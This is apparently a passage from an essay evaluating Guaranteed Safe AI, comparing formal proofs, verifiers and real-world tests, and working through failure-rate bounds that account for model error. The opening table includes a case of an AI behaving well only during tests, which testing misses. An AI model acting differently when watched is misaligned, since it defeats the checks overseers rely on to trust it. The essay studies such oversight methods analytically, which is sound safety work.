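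| A severe storm comes once in ten years | Probably misses it | Probably gives the AI no practice | Holds if the limit allows for the storm |
| The AI behaves well only during tests | Misses it | May not correct it | Unaffected, if the verifier checks every output |

All three methods rest on assumptions, so Dalrymple and colleagues are right that a demand for certainty would defeat them all. But specific objections affect some methods more than others. Omitted causes threaten proofs more than tests, because a real test can reveal a cause that nobody had listed. Tests are more vulnerable to changing conditions and rare events.

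The final step of their reply is also doubtful, because people can have good evidence that something is safe enough without being able to model it. Doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it worked. Neither such evidence nor a proof about an uncertain model *ensures* safety in the strict sense.

The reply also weakens the position paper's argument that testing is inadequate partly because it relies on strong assumptions. If fallible assumptions do not disqualify a proof, they do not disqualify a test either, and the two sides have to compare how credible their assumptions are. Ammann is more careful in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, saying only that it is not clear that GS AI needs more assumptions, or more contentious ones, than other approaches. That seems right for modelling a pipe whose capacity engineers can measure,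 but not for modelling how millions of readers will respond to a chatbot.

### What a proof adds

A proof that cannot give certainty may still be useful. The more serious criticism is that it adds too little to existing methods to justify the resources it requires.

How much a proof adds to testing depends on whether the two methods miss the same dangerous plans. Dalrymple and colleagues give the standard calculation for two redundant components: if each fails at most once in n cases and their failures are independent, both fail together at most once in n². Suppose that testers miss 1 dangerous plan in 100, and that a verifier with a flawed world model also approves 1 in 100. If these mistakes are independent, only 1 dangerous plan in 10,000 gets past both. But if the testers use a simulator built from the verifier's world model, the same plans may get past both, in which case 1 in 100 still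 gets through and the proof adds nothing.

This favours combining proofs with real-world tests, which Ammann also recommends. It also means an imperfect world model can be worth having, as long as its gaps differ from those of the other safeguards. But a proof could increase the risk if people trusted it so much that they dropped a better safeguard.

### Does the word "guarantee" change the argument?

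Critics can answer that proponents of GS AI have more to justify because they claim more than a tester who reports finding no failures. Andrew Dickson, whom Ammann quotes, says he would find the use of formal models much more reasonable if researchers wanted only rough estimates of failure rates. He thinks most advocates instead expect proofs that "effectively guarantee failure rates of 0%".

Ammann calls this a false dichotomy, because a proof can also establish an upper limit on a probability, for example that a component's temperature has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15°C. She acknowledges that the weakest guarantees, which only estimate such a limit, may leave out some possibilities at any given time.

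She is right that a proved bound of 1% is neither a promise of zero failures nor a rough guess. But we still have to include the chance that the model is wrong, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg do in their calculation. If that chance is 5%, and nobody knows what would happen in that case, the tightest bound anyone can claim for the real component is about 6% (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01). Dickson's complaint is therefore fair when someone advertises the 1% as a guarantee about the world. The 6% is the kind of estimate he said he would accept, provided the 5% behind it can be defended.
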